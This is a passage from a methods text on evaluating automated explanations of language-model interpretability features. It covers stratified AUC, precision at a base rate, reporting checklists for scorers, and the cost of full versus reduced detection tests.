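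Features can be compared using AUC against all non-activating text, weighted by stratum, together with precision at one reference base rate. AUC on hard negatives is less suitable because one feature's near misses may be much harder than another's. Showing results separately for rare and common features also helps. The Boltz-1 study first compared stable and unstable features matched for frequency and found no difference, but the matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no feature was clearly interpretable.

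Someone who relies on an explanation in practice needs to know its precision and hit rate at the cutoff and base rate of that setting. If the text comes from a different source, they also need to measure the hard share and the false-alarm rates again.

Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats every rule in a chosen set of rules that ignore the explanation, and the score with a shuffled explanation does not beat them all.

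A paper also has to describe the test itself. Van der Ben and colleagues' checklist covers the body of text, the sampling of activating examples, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. They suggest repeating the test on several random draws and treating the scores with caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5, or if the overlap between top features is less than twice what chance would predict. Their checklist doesn't include the scorer, so a paper that reports a bias-corrected test should also give the scorer's exact version, its prompt and the cutoff, because the criterion can change with any of them.

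### Cost, and what a cheaper test gives up

In 2024, EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, less than a cent per feature. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. The full test described here adds enough cost to cancel much of that saving.

Suppose the test uses 100 activating passages, 200 hard negatives, 3,000 easy negatives and 300 passages with shuffled explanations, or 3,600 prompts per feature. Paulo and colleagues estimated a cost of $588 for 100,000 features with 100 passages each. At that rate, 3,600 passages would cost about $0.21 per feature. Their prompts each contained five passages, so giving every passage its own copy of the instructions and explanation could raise the cost up to fivefold, to $1.06 per feature. A comparison on 250 features would therefore cost at most $265,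 and 100,000 features would cost $21,000 to $106,000.

Most of the money goes on easy negatives. A smaller test with 50 activating, 50 hard, 50 easy and 50 shuffled items would cost about one-eighteenth as much. It would still give an AUC for each stratum, but it could not establish the precision of a single rare feature's explanation. It would be better at estimating averages, since 250 features would provide 12,500 easy negatives, enough to estimate an average false-alarm rate of around 0.1% for each explainer. A researcher could therefore run the small test on every feature and save the full one for the explanations that people will use. The full test needs fresh passages, because features selected for high scores will have scored well partly by luck.

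Weighted sampling could make the full test cheaper. Having three people label every image for one neuron and one explanation would have cost Oikarinen and colleagues about $600. Their methods for sampling images and combining ratings reduced the total for their study from $108,000 to $720. They measured this saving for correlation on image models, so it may differ for precision on text. The sampling can depend on the explanation, because the weights correct for this as long as every passage has some chance of being drawn.

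The graded answers can also help test whether an explanation separates a feature from its neighbours. McCann estimates that this would take about 32 times the resources of one detection score. If the hard negatives come from those neighbours, a researcher can compute much of it from log odds already collected for the detection test, excluding activating passages on which the neighbour is also active.

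Putting several passages in each prompt is a less attractive way to reduce the cost. Using five passages per prompt would cut it by at most four-fifths, but the answers would depend on which passages appeared together. Replacing log odds with yes-or-no answers saves almost nothing and removes the information needed to separate sensitivity from the criterion. Some commercial models don't provide answer probabilities. For those, a rating from 1 to 4 is a reasonable substitute, though its many ties make the top of the ranking less precise.
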